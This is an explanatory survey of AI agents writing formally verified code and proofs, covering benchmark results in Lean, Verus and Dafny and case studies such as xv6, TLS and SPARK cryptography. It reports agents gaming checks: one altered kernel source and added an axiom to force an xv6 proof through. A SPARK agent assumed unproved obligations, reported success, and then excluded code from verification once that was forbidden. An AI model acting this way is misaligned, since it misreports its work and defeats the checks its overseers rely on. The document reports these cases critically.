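*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each task provides a formal specification, and the model writes the code and a proof that the code meets it. Many of the tasks started as ordinary programming exercises, and a language model wrote their specifications. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks.

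The Lean score is out of date. In Yao's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of the specifications taken from this benchmark. Newer models explain only part of the improvement. When Yao used the benchmark's original method and didn't let models reason before answering, the latest closed American models did about as well as those of 2025. Scores rose when Yao switched to the agent loop.

VERINA is a benchmark of 189 short Lean problems that tests how well models write specifications, code and proofs. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best model found fewer than 5 per cent of the proofs with a single attempt at each. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI for formal verification, announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100 per cent. The company says the benchmark's developers confirmed the result.

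Even a perfect score on such problems is weak evidence that a system can verify larger software. A VERINA problem depends on about three definitions of its own. Xin and colleagues found that 13 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's successful VERINA proofs consisted of a single call to an automatic tactic, while none of its successful proofs in their own benchmark did.

### One function inside a real system

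VeruSAGE-Bench consists of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that experts verified in Verus, including operating systems, storage systems and a key-value store. Each task is one function or lemma with its proof removed, in a single file that contains everything the proof needs, including the statements of any lemmas the experts used. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 25 or fewer in earlier Verus benchmarks.

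Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94 per cent of the tasks. Each took about 15 minutes and cost about $13.65. With similar general-purpose coding agents, Sonnet 4.5 proved 81 per cent, GPT-5 50 per cent and o4-mini 17 per cent. Yang and colleagues also built a more elaborate agent that plans each step and passes it to one of at least 16 specialised helpers. This agent raised o4-mini's score to 41 per cent but lowered Sonnet 4.5's to 67 per cent. That fits Yao's finding that strong models often do better with a plain loop.

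One of the eight systems, the operating system Atmosphere, was not yet public when Yang and colleagues received its code. Opus 4.5 still completed 93 per cent of Atmosphere's 157 proof tasks, so memorized proofs can't explain the high score. This is better evidence about memorization than any of Aria's tests provide.

Sonnet 4.5 completed proofs for 23 of 25 Atmosphere functions that lacked finished ones. The developers had left partial proofs for 17 of them. The model finished 16 of these when given the partial proof, but only six when it started from scratch.

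Scores on VeriSoftBench, the set of 500 Lean theorems, were much lower. Gemini 3 Pro did best, proving 41.0 per cent when given the project definitions and lemmas that the human proof relied on, and 34.8 per cent when also given as much of the rest of the project as would fit. In the same two settings, Opus 4.5 proved 31.2 and 23.2 per cent, and GPT-5.2 proved 12.6 and 10.8 per cent. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained mainly on mathematics, proved 5.6 and 5.2 per cent.

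Opus 4.5 scored 94 per cent on VeruSAGE-Bench, which uses Verus, and 31 per cent on VeriSoftBench, which uses Lean. In Verus, a logic solver fills in many small steps that a Lean proof has to spell out. On VeruSAGE-Bench, Opus could also run the verifier any number of times and search the standard library. On VeriSoftBench, each model had eight attempts with up to three rounds of correction, and could use only the information in its prompt. An agent with access to the project files would probably have scored higher on VeriSoftBench.

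Scores were lower for theorems with longer dependency chains. Given the relevant definitions and lemmas, Gemini proved 38.0 per cent of theorems whose longest chain had one to three links, 25.5 per cent of the intermediate group, and 21.1 per cent of those with seven or more. All three rates are below Gemini's overall 41.0 per cent, which suggests an error in one of the figures, so only the downward trend is reliable.

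### Taking the lemmas away

Experts had used lemmas in 460 of the VeruSAGE tasks, and Yang and colleagues retested the models on these tasks with the lemmas removed. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71 to 57 per cent, while Opus 4.5's fell only from 92 to 87 per cent. Opus could usually work out the missing steps, but it cost an average of $52 per task.

Opus had much more trouble with Anvil's controller, which manages software on a cluster of machines. It proved 83 per cent of the normal tasks from this project but only 41 per cent of those without lemmas, at $96 each. It failed on one task after spending more than $500. The human proofs in this project often start by strengthening an invariant until every step of the system preserves it. Yang and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 couldn't do this, and they attribute Opus's failures on the project's normal tasks to the same problem. They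 suggest this step is counter-intuitive because the prover has to attempt a stronger statement than the one it needs to prove.

Xin and colleagues found a larger effect on 100 of their Lean theorems. Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 per cent of them when it could see the statements of earlier lemmas in the same file and 41 per cent when it couldn't. Aristotle, a specialised prover from the company Harmonic, proved 69 per cent with the lemma statements.

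Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph scored 94 per cent on VeriSoftBench, compared with 69 per cent for Aristotle and 65 per cent for Gemini. The Aristotle and Gemini scores come from the easier set-up with 100 theorems and visible lemmas, so Aleph's probably does too. Aleph's score shouldn't be compared with the 41.0 per cent on the full benchmark.

Silva and colleagues built 819 series of tasks from six Verus projects, 10,095 tasks in all, by gradually removing lemmas. Each series ranges from an easiest task, where the agent has to prove one lemma, to a hardest, where it has to prove the final result with no lemmas. For example, the function that checks a sorted list has a series of 24 tasks.

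Silva and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 60 of the series, with a budget of $5 per attempt. The best configuration proved the hardest task in 52 of the 60, but they estimate that it would succeed more than half the time on only 35 per cent of the tasks in those series. The second figure is much lower because most of the failures were in the longest series. One series from Anvil contains 894 of the 2,784 tasks in the sample, so a few very large proofs largely determine the score. The budget may also explain some failures, since $5 is about a twentieth of what Opus spent per task on Anvil's controller without lemmas.

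In its successful proofs, GPT-6 Sol rarely recreated the missing lemmas and usually divided the problem differently. Current models can evidently invent lemmas for most functions, but still have trouble with proofs that need a long chain of them.

### Vero

The tests described so far each concern a single result. Ye and colleagues designed Vero, the benchmark whose audit exposed faulty specifications, to test whether an agent can verify a whole project. Its 43 Lean projects include smart contracts, parsers, cryptographic code and data structures. They contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, or about 63 specifications per project. The agent receives the specifications and the definitions they use, but must come up with its own lemmas.

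The agent has 90 minutes for each project. In one mode it proves that the supplied code meets the specifications, and in the other it also writes the code. A project counts as complete only if every specification passes, because an unproved specification may hide a bug.

| Configuration | Projects completed, writing code and proof | Projects completed, code supplied | Specifications passed, writing code and proof | Specifications passed, code supplied |
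|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 | 87.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 47.0% | 45.7% |

Ten projects defeated every configuration in both modes. The weaker configurations didn't complete any project that GPT-5.5 at very high effort had missed in both modes. That configuration cost the most to run but the least per completed project, at about $106 when it also wrote the code. (Ye and colleagues had to estimate much of the spending, because many runs ended before reporting their costs.)

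Newer models have replaced all of these, and no Vero scores for the newer ones seem to be public. The closest recent evidence comes from the series of Verus tasks, where GPT-6 also had many successes and a few large failures.

### Why the failures must cluster

The best configuration passed 87.3 per cent of specifications, which seems hard to reconcile with completing only 27 of 43 projects. In fact, 27 is far more than one would expect if the failures were independent. The chance of passing all the specifications in an average project would then be

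0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. Smaller projects would have a better chance, since the number of specifications ranges from nine to 203. Even with the actual sizes, the expected number of complete projects is only about 0.7.

GPT-5.5 failed 343 specifications, all in 16 projects, and more than half of the failures were in three projects where it scored zero.

Some of the clustering comes from the grading rules. If one module of the agent's code doesn't compile, every specification in the project can fail, and about a third of GPT-5.5's failures were build errors. The grader also rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that requires trusting Lean's compiler. In a project for Base58, a way of writing data as text, this rule caused all 28 of GPT-5.5's failures when it wrote the code. Base58 is one of the ten projects that no configuration completed, but GPT-5.5 would have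 completed it if the grader had accepted these proofs.

The other clusters are more informative. One project is a smart contract for a piggy bank, which accepts deposits until its owner smashes it. All eight runs (four configurations in two modes) proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed to prove the other six. Each of the 17 describes a single call, such as an attempt to deposit a negative amount, and an agent can prove it by going through the cases. The remaining six concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole history of calls.

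Under one of the six specifications, the contract's recorded balance must equal the money it actually holds whenever no payments are waiting to go out. To prove this for every reachable state, an agent has to show that each step preserves some invariant. The specification is too weak to be that invariant because it covers only states without waiting payments, and the system also passes through states with them. The invariant has to account for the waiting payments too. An agent that doesn't find a suitable invariant fails all the specifications that depend on it.

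On the benchmark, agents failed most often on specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs, with a failure rate of 47.1 per cent. They also failed more often on specifications that call the same function repeatedly. Specifications that only refer to another module were hardly any harder. The difficulty seems to come more from properties that hold across many steps or inputs than from the number of files involved.

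### Building a library of lemmas

In another project, a smart contract stores deposits in a tree. One specification requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one at a time. The obvious method is induction on the size of the batch, but the inductive step fails because the original claim doesn't include the facts that the tree is still valid after the earlier deposits and that its height and other settings haven't changed.

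GPT-5.5 solved this by proving a stronger claim that combined five facts, including the missing ones. The stronger claim is easier to prove because induction lets the prover assume all five facts about the earlier deposits. The agent wrote 99 lemmas for the project's 79 specifications, starting with simple facts about lists of bits and building up to the contract. Many of the final proofs were then only a few lines long.

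Of the 82 runs that completed a project, 80 used at least one lemma in the proofs of two or more specifications, and 65 used at least one in the proofs of five or more. Lemmas typically made up over 70 per cent of the proof text. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents need to build libraries of shared lemmas to verify whole projects. The figures fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because the researchers report no comparable figures for unfinished projects, whose proofs may also have shared lemmas.

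They also examined chains of lemmas in the projects that GPT-5.5 completed when given the code. The other runs passed about 80 per cent of the specifications for which GPT-5.5 had needed no helper lemma. Where its proof had a chain of at least four lemmas, the pass rate fell to 50.6 per cent for runs that also wrote the code and 39.1 per cent for those that did not. Long chains take longer to write, so the time limit may explain part of the decline.

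Agents rarely revised their code when a proof got stuck. In a project on polynomials, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that the specifications also defined, so it needed to prove a lemma that the two versions agree. Attempts at this lemma appear in 16 of the draft files it left behind. It could have copied the specification's version into its code, which would have made the lemma trivial.

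An agent can prove much more when it writes the code itself. For a library of sorted containers, GPT-5.5 replaced binary search with a scan from the start of the list, which is slower but much easier to reason about. It proved all 49 specifications for its own code, but only 24 for the supplied code. Overall, however, in 17 cases an agent completed a project only with the supplied code, and in 13 only with its own.

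### The time limit as a rival explanation

The agents may simply have run out of time. Ninety minutes for 63 specifications is about 86 seconds each, whereas Aria averaged over five minutes per lemma on Iris. Nearly two-thirds of the Vero runs hit the time limit.

Lack of time probably explains much of the weaker configurations' performance. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 hadn't started a proof for about 78 per cent of the specifications they failed. When Opus wrote both code and proof, it typically had 195 lines of proof after half an hour and 811 at the end. Most of that growth came in the last thirty minutes.

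The explanation fits GPT-5.5 at very high effort less well. The model completed 25 of its 27 projects in the first 45 minutes and the other two in the second half. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, so most were not close to completion.

Still, an agent that makes little progress in its last half hour may not have reached its limit. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-5.5 failed to prove seven specifications of the deposit contract, including its main invariant, but later proved them all. Ye and colleagues infer that budget and organisation, not ability, had limited it. GPT-5.4 made a similar late jump on the hardest of Yao's problems. Running the same agents on the ten unsolved projects for several days would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

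### Why Iris was easier to complete

Aria proved all 4,257 Iris lemmas, but it had the experts' lemmas to work from. An agent in Vero receives only the final requirements and has to devise the steps in between, so Aria's result does not show that agents can already handle large projects.

Aria ran on Opus 4.7. Its successor, Opus 4.8, completed at most ten of Vero's 43 projects in either mode, even though most of them involve much easier mathematics than Iris. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Aria had more time per lemma and its model had probably seen Iris in training, whereas Vero's projects had no public Lean proofs. But the tests that removed lemmas and changed nothing else also suggest that the main obstacle to verifying larger software is currently finding the invariants and intermediate lemmas.

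### What the benchmarks leave out

Vero's projects are small for repositories. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code and more than 1,000 lines of proof per project, whereas seL4 has thousands of lines of C code. Vero's results don't show how the success rate changes between those sizes.

Yang and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on larger projects in their original repositories, where it had to find the relevant code itself. It proved all three tasks they tried in the key-value store, at 2.2 times the earlier cost. In Atmosphere, which has more than 150 files, it proved one of two tasks. It had solved the other when everything was in one file, but this time it used up its token allowance after an hour, at a cost of more than $40.

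Concurrency is largely missing too. Ye and colleagues left out concurrent protocols because the protocols' existing formal descriptions don't translate into a Lean project of moderate size. VeruSAGE-Bench includes parts of concurrent systems, but excludes the Verus features for reasoning about threads that share memory. Aria's work on Iris shows that agents can prove lemmas about concurrent programs, but not that they can find the invariants for a new program.

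The benchmarks also start from specifications that people have written or reviewed, except for those that test specification writing on short problems, such as VERINA. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a system-wide requirement into the right specification for each function while fixing bugs in the code.

Finally, the benchmarks stop once the proof is complete. Real software keeps changing, and an edit to one function can break proofs throughout a project. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers will pay for repairs if they cost tens of dollars per function, as the harder VeruSAGE tasks did.

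## Complete systems verified with agents

Teams have used agents to verify systems much larger than the projects in Vero. In each case, experts steered the agents for days or months, so the results show what people and agents can do together, which the benchmarks don't measure.

### The xv6 operating system

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. It runs programs on several processor cores at once, and its file system is designed to survive power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with Claude Code in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its developers had not written it with verification in mind.

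The main theorem specifies what may appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of several listed error messages. The theorem also covers commands that write files, read them back and pass one program's output to another. It holds regardless of the order in which the cores, the disk and the interrupts act, and even if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts.

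The underlying, more general theorem is that the kernel always preserves its own invariants. It implies that no user program, verified or not, can corrupt the kernel's memory, and that the file system stays consistent after a crash. The proof covers every instruction that a processor could run with a user program's privileges, and shows that each one either leaves the kernel's protections in place or passes control to the kernel.

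These are safety properties, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it does print. They did not prove noninterference, so secrets might still leak from one process to another. The kernel can still halt when it runs out of entries in certain internal tables.

### How the proof fits together

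The theorem is about the bytes the compiler produced, not the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. To reason about those bytes, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built the MachCSL framework, which models the whole computer. It uses the official description of RISC-V, written in the Sail language, for the processor. They added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the serial port, the interrupt controller and power failures.

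Concurrency is the main difficulty. Suppose several cores run this function, which adds 1 to a shared counter:

```
acquire(&lk);
count++;
release(&lk);
```

The processor may carry out `count++` as a load, an addition and a store. If another core changed the counter between the load and the store, the store would overwrite that change. The lock prevents this, but a direct proof would still have to cover every way the cores' instructions can interleave.

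MachCSL avoids this by building on Iris, the logic for concurrent programs that Aria was tested on. In Iris, a proof can use a memory location only if it *owns* the location, and two proofs can't have exclusive ownership of the same location at once. Let l be the address of the lock and P the data it protects, here the counter. The lock has this invariant:

*Address l holds a value v, and either v = 0 and the invariant owns P, or v = 1.*

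`acquire` writes 1 to l and reads the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so `acquire` tries again. If it was 0, ownership of P passes from the invariant to the caller. The caller then owns the counter, so the proof of `count++` can treat the load, addition and store as though no other core existed. `release` returns P to the invariant. A general theorem shows that if every part of the proof follows these rules, the conclusions hold for every interleaving.

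Ordinary postconditions don't fit this setting, because a processor never finishes, and an interrupt can divert it between any two instructions. A function's specification therefore states that if the machine can safely keep running from the point where the function returns, then it can safely start the function now. The caller's proof must establish that the machine can safely continue after the return. This chain of obligations ends at the first instruction after power-on, where the proof has ownership of the entire machine.

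The final theorem no longer mentions the specifications of individual functions. If an agent wrote one that was too weak, the proof of some caller would fail, so people don't need to review them all, only the final statement. That statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the Sail model. This is a lot to read, but much less than the project's 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

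### Why agents make this affordable

Proofs about machine code involve a great deal of tedious detail. At one point, for example, xv6 computes the position of a record in a table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of a record. The compiler avoids the slow division instruction. Since 360 = 8 × 45, it shifts the number right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a constant M chosen so that

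45 × M ≡ 1 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The proof has to establish that, for exact multiples of 45, multiplying by the constant M in 64-bit arithmetic gives the same result as dividing by 45. It also has to cover the kernel's 8,725 instructions. Any change to the source can move addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs about unrelated functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich think such work would be impractical by hand.

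Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, and ordinary tools generated the rest. About 725,000 lines concern the kernel itself, or 109 for each line of its source, compared with 23 for each line of C in seL4's first proof. People don't have to read the proofs, so their length matters mainly for checking time, which is about 81 minutes for everything on 24 cores. The agents made some proofs longer to make them faster to check, by spelling out steps that a human would have left to a slow automatic tactic.

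The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several cloud computers. Subscriptions have a flat rate, so this figure understates the computing involved. The surviving records cover about 91 per cent of the sessions and show 235 million output tokens and 174 billion input tokens. Nearly all the input was repeated text that the provider had cached. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, the input alone would have cost about $17,000.

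### What the two researchers did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. They used most of them to tell an agent which function to prove next. They used the longer ones to settle design questions, which the agents handled badly.

In the file system, for example, the agents first wrote every specification in terms of the bytes in disk blocks. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. The agents completed the work after the researchers made them define files, directories and a file tree as abstract objects and state the specifications in those terms. They also needed help deciding which function should own which piece of shared memory, but could usually do the proof once this was clear.

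Without a good design, an agent could go on adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to a proof. When this happened, the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. The researchers admit that whenever they had to start again, they had not fully understood the problem themselves. One agent was stuck for two days redesigning the proof of the disk cache, until the researchers had two other agents criticise its plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours.

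The agents' reports were not always a reliable guide to progress. Near the end, the researchers asked an agent to file away the finished parts of the project, and it replied that crash safety was unfinished. The existing theorem assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk after every power failure, so it could not show that files survive. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

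### The bugs in xv6

The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the program `grep`. One of the kernel bugs concerned the disk record that describes each file. The kernel also keeps a copy of the record in memory, with a count of how many processes are using it. When a process deletes a file and nobody else is using it, the kernel should free the record. The following sequence could go wrong:

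1. Process A deletes a file. The kernel marks the disk record as free, but hasn't yet lowered the count from 1 to 0.
2. Process B creates a file and receives the same record. The count rises to 2.
3. B deletes its file, and the count falls to 1. The kernel frees a record only when its last user leaves, so it doesn't free this one.
4. The kernel finishes A's deletion and lowers the count to 0. It has already done the freeing for A, so it doesn't do it again.

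No file uses the record now, but the disk lists it as occupied until the next restart. The fix is to lower the count before marking the record as free.

This bug was discovered when an agent could not verify the function that allocates records. The agent didn't recognise that the code was at fault. In one attempt it changed the kernel's source to make the proof work, and in another it added an axiom. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source, and the second because an automatic check lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

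Ordinary testing would have had trouble finding some of the other bugs. After loading a new program, a core could run leftover instructions from an earlier one that had used the same memory. Another bug would have appeared only on hardware that follows the RISC-V specification at startup, and the developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, an emulator that does not. Writing the specifications exposed another bug. A request to kill process number 0 marked an unused slot as killed, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants, but it made the specification of the `kill` command very odd.

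The official RISC-V description also had a bug. When a processor uses a page of memory, it may record this in the page's table entry. The description let the processor do so without checking that the entry was still valid, so one core could restore an entry that another had just deleted. An agent found the thirteenth and last bug while translating the finished proofs into Lean. Sail's Lean version of the description evaluated the second half of an "and", including any side effects, even when the first half was false.

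Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model of the computer with a RISC-V board, a simulated processor and QEMU, and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, the model's disk always handled requests in order, while QEMU's sometimes didn't. The first memory model was also too simple, because every core saw all writes in a single order. The researchers corrected both and redid the affected proofs. Until then, the proofs were valid, but only for a simpler machine than the one xv6 runs on. The current memory model is still stricter than RISC-V requires, so the theorem doesn't cover every processor that RISC-V allows.

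### A garbage collector and TLS 1.3 in F*

*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter by the developers of the F* verifier, describes two other large systems. One is a garbage collector for the programming language OCaml, which frees memory that a program can no longer reach. Agents wrote all of the code and proofs, more than 100,000 lines, in F* and Pulse, an extension of F* for programs that modify memory. F* translates the result into C code that can replace the collector in OCaml 4.14.0, and the developers have tested it with that version's compiler and runtime.

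The other system implements TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web connections. It also has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof. The C code can set up connections with OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, and exchange data over them.

The chapter is too brief to show how strong these results are. It gives no time, cost or list of bugs for either system, and doesn't specify who wrote the specifications or exactly what they require. The exact requirements matter a great deal for a garbage collector, because one that never freed anything would satisfy a specification that only prohibited discarding data the program can still reach. For TLS, the successful connections with OpenSSL are useful independent evidence that the code handles the message format correctly, but they provide little evidence of how it treats malicious messages.

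In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues from the group describe the human role in more detail for smaller tasks, such as verified data structures and translations of unverified code. They say that the expert describes the problem in ordinary language, reviews the specifications that agents write, and occasionally supplies a key invariant. That is much less than Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to do for xv6. The size of the system probably explains much of the difference, since a kernel needs many more layers of abstraction than a data structure.

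### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software from the German company secunet. It includes encryption and signature algorithms, some of them designed to resist quantum computers, as well as TLS 1.3, a messaging client and prototypes of two other network protocols. The agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code in SPARK, a version of the Ada language made for verification. The collection has about 77,700 lines, and SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

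The number of obligations doesn't indicate how much they guarantee. Philipp reports functional correctness for the hash functions, the AES cipher, the key-exchange algorithm X25519 and some parsers. For the post-quantum algorithms and the network protocols, the proofs show little more than the absence of run-time errors. More than 5,000 of the obligations belong to a hash map for which a person wrote the code and specification and the agent wrote only the proof. For the rest, agents wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them against the published standards. The supervisor chose between the agents' proposals but wrote no code or proofs.

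Two bugs in the agents' code show how little a proof about run-time errors can cover. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values: a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening messages, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The standard requires

hash(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier),

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The agent put X before H. This causes no overflow or invalid memory access, so the proof succeeded. The opening exchange succeeded as well, because it doesn't use these keys. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a separate implementation.

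The other bug was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum algorithm with several security levels. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the lowest level. The code passed the official tests for that level, and only the tests for the higher levels exposed the mistake.

The agent also cheated. When it could not prove some obligations in an early version of another algorithm, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp added a rule against this to its instructions, the agent began excluding whole pieces of code from verification. Some code, such as the code that handles network connections, legitimately needs to be excluded, so exclusions couldn't be banned automatically and people had to look for abuses.

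The proofs don't cover the source of random numbers, the compiler or the security of the protocols themselves. Philipp used automatic tests, not proofs, to look for timing leaks in several of the algorithms. Three of the modules, including FrodoKEM and SSH, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

### The Move borrow checker

Move is a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that control digital assets on a blockchain. Its borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to data after the data has moved or changed in a forbidden way. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, formalised the checker in Lean and proved it correct in 27 working days. The result is 39,000 lines long, according to Lean's developers.

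Unlike the others, this project concerns the rules of a language rather than one particular program. A central part of such a proof shows that each step of a program that has passed the checker preserves the properties the checker guarantees. This part has a case for every kind of instruction, and many cases are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 handled the routine cases, copied successful patterns from one case to another and repaired broken proofs.

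Sergey still had to supply the new ideas. Reasoning about calls between functions took him two days. He also worked out how to prove the *weakening lemmas*, which show that a fact remains true under additional assumptions. The theorem is about the rules as he wrote them in Lean, so it protects Move users only if the real compiler follows the same rules.

### Comparing the effort with hand-made proofs

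Three of these reports compare the effort their projects took with an estimate or record of similar work done by hand. For xv6, the obvious comparison is seL4, a kernel of similar size.

| Work | Effort with agents | Effort by hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6, compared with seL4 | Two people for 102 days | About 25 person-years | About 45 |
| FrodoKEM in SPARK | About 6 hours of supervision | About six weeks for a junior developer | 20 to 40 |
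| Smaller F* tasks | Three experts for two weeks | About half a year (estimate) | 4 or 13 |
| Move borrow checker | 27 working days | Five to six months (estimate) | 4 to 5 |

The ratio for the F* tasks is about 4 if "half a year" means one person's time, and 13 if it means all three experts' time.

The largest ratio comes from comparing xv6 with seL4, which is the least fair of the comparisons. The seL4 theorems include confidentiality, while the xv6 theorems instead cover several cores, a file system and interrupts while the kernel is running. The seL4 team also had to work out how to verify a kernel, and its 25 person-years include work on models that it later dropped. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started with Iris, the Sail description of RISC-V and published methods for proving that storage survives a crash, each of which took other people years to develop. Even so, these differences would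 have to account for a very large factor in the effort to cancel the saving entirely.

The FrodoKEM comparison uses a real project with a similar goal, but it compares a developer's whole working time with only the supervisor's hours. It also leaves out the time the agent and the verifier spent running, and the two people had different levels of experience. Philipp lowers the ratio from 40 to 20 to allow for review and preparing the agent's instructions, and calls the comparison illustrative.

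The F* and Move figures compare working with agents to working by hand, for the same proofs and the same people. However, nobody did those proofs by hand, so the baseline is a guess by people who already knew how the work had turned out. Read most cautiously, the table suggests a roughly four- to fivefold saving for experts.

All these projects also started from an existing design. xv6 and Move's borrow checker already existed, OCaml already had a garbage collector, and published standards define TLS and FrodoKEM. Someone building a new system must also decide what it should do, and agents may save less time on that.

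### What the case reports leave unknown

Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published the xv6 proofs, and Philipp has published his code and proofs, so other people can rerun the checkers to confirm that the theorems hold. The figures for hours worked are self-reported, and rerunning the checkers would not confirm them or show whether another team could work as quickly. To replicate the figures, a second team would have to verify a comparable system with agents and keep similar records.

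Failed projects are the largest gap in the published evidence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are unusually open about the attempts they threw away, but their project eventually succeeded. Philipp says that his agents completed every module they attempted, and that the only task he abandoned was a brief attempt to settle whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A team that gives up after three months has much less reason to write a report. If nine teams had failed for every one that succeeded, the published cases might look the same. The developers of Vero avoided this problem by choosing 43 projects in advance and reporting the result for each.

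The people involved also had unusual expertise. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and he and Zeldovich have worked on verified file systems for over a decade. Members of the F* group built the verifier that their agents used, and Sergey does research on programming languages. People with this background can tell when an agent is stuck because its specification describes disk blocks instead of files, and they know what to ask for instead. Philipp's project needed less guidance, but most of its modules have only proofs about run-time errors, which require far fewer decisions about what to specify.

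## Keeping proofs valid when the code changes

A proof is checked for one version of a program, against one specification, using one version of the tools, and developers keep changing all three. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that these changes would defeat formal verification. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, quotes their view that there is no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original. If they were right, verifying each new release would take as much work as verifying the first.

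### Three ways a proof breaks

Changing the code can break a proof even if the program still behaves the same, because proofs often refer to the way the code is written. If the specification changes, the code may need no edits, but the old proof establishes the wrong statement. A new version of the verification tool can also break a proof when the code and specification are unchanged, for example because a lemma was renamed.

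The following Lean program defines a bank account and a function that adds money to it:

```
structure Account where
  owner   : Nat
  balance : Nat

def deposit (a : Account) (n : Nat) : Account :=
  { a with balance := a.balance + n }

theorem deposit_zero : ∀ a : Account, deposit a 0 = a
  | ⟨o, b⟩ => rfl
```

The theorem is that depositing nothing leaves an account unchanged. Its proof splits the account into its two fields, `o` and `b`, then uses `rfl` to have Lean confirm that both sides compute to the same result.

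Suppose a programmer adds a third field, `frozen : Bool`. The `deposit` function still works, because it copies every field it doesn't mention, and the theorem is still true. But the proof fails, because it lists two fields and an account now has three. The repair is to list the new one:

```
  | ⟨o, b, f⟩ => rfl
```

A proof that never listed the fields would have survived. Here `rfl` alone is enough:

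```
theorem deposit_zero (a : Account) : deposit a 0 = a := rfl
```

Other proofs fail because the code is now wrong. Suppose the program also has a function `same`, which compares the owners and balances of two accounts, and a proof that any two accounts it reports as the same are equal. Adding a `frozen` field to accounts makes that theorem false, because two accounts may now differ only in that field. Editing the proof won't help, so the programmer has to make `same` compare the new field too.

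### Names and the order of goals

In a proof assistant, each step depends on the state left by earlier steps. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, gives the example of Rocq's `intros` tactic, which can choose names for a theorem's assumptions automatically. A small change to the theorem can change those names, and later steps that use the old ones fail. The order of goals also matters. The Rocq proof of "Q and P" shown earlier proves Q first and then P. If the statement is changed to "P and Q", each step addresses the wrong goal.

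Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how easily proofs break. They produced 458 rewritten versions of the short Lean programs in the VERINA benchmark, each proved in Lean to be equivalent to its original. Then they checked the original proofs, unaltered, against the new versions.

One kind of rewrite moved a function's body into a new helper function. Only 2.2 per cent of VERINA's human-written proofs still worked afterwards, compared with 10 to 25 per cent of the proofs by three AI models trained for proving. Nearly all the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its body. After the rewrite, that body is only a call to the helper, so there may be nothing for the next step to simplify. The usual repair is to name the helper too, so that the proof also replaces the helper's name with its body. This fixed 109 of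 the 139 failures where such an edit was possible.

Across all the rewrites, the models' proofs remained valid 16 to 20 percentage points more often than human proofs of the same theorems. That comparison covers at most 25 short programs without recursion, and nobody had written the human proofs to withstand code changes. The rewrites did not include new algorithms or data structures, which probably make proofs harder to repair.

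### Why solvers are sensitive to irrelevant edits

With an automated program verifier such as Dafny, even renaming a variable can make a proof fail. Donaldson traces the problem to the way solvers handle statements about every value of a variable. The invariant for the array program includes m ≥ a[k] for every k from 0 to i−1. The solver can't try every k, so it uses rules of thumb to pick values, often by looking for matching terms such as a[i] elsewhere in the problem. Each choice adds facts, which may prompt further choices. Depending on the order of these choices, the solver may find a proof within a second or run past the time limit. Renaming a variable or swapping two assumptions can change that order.

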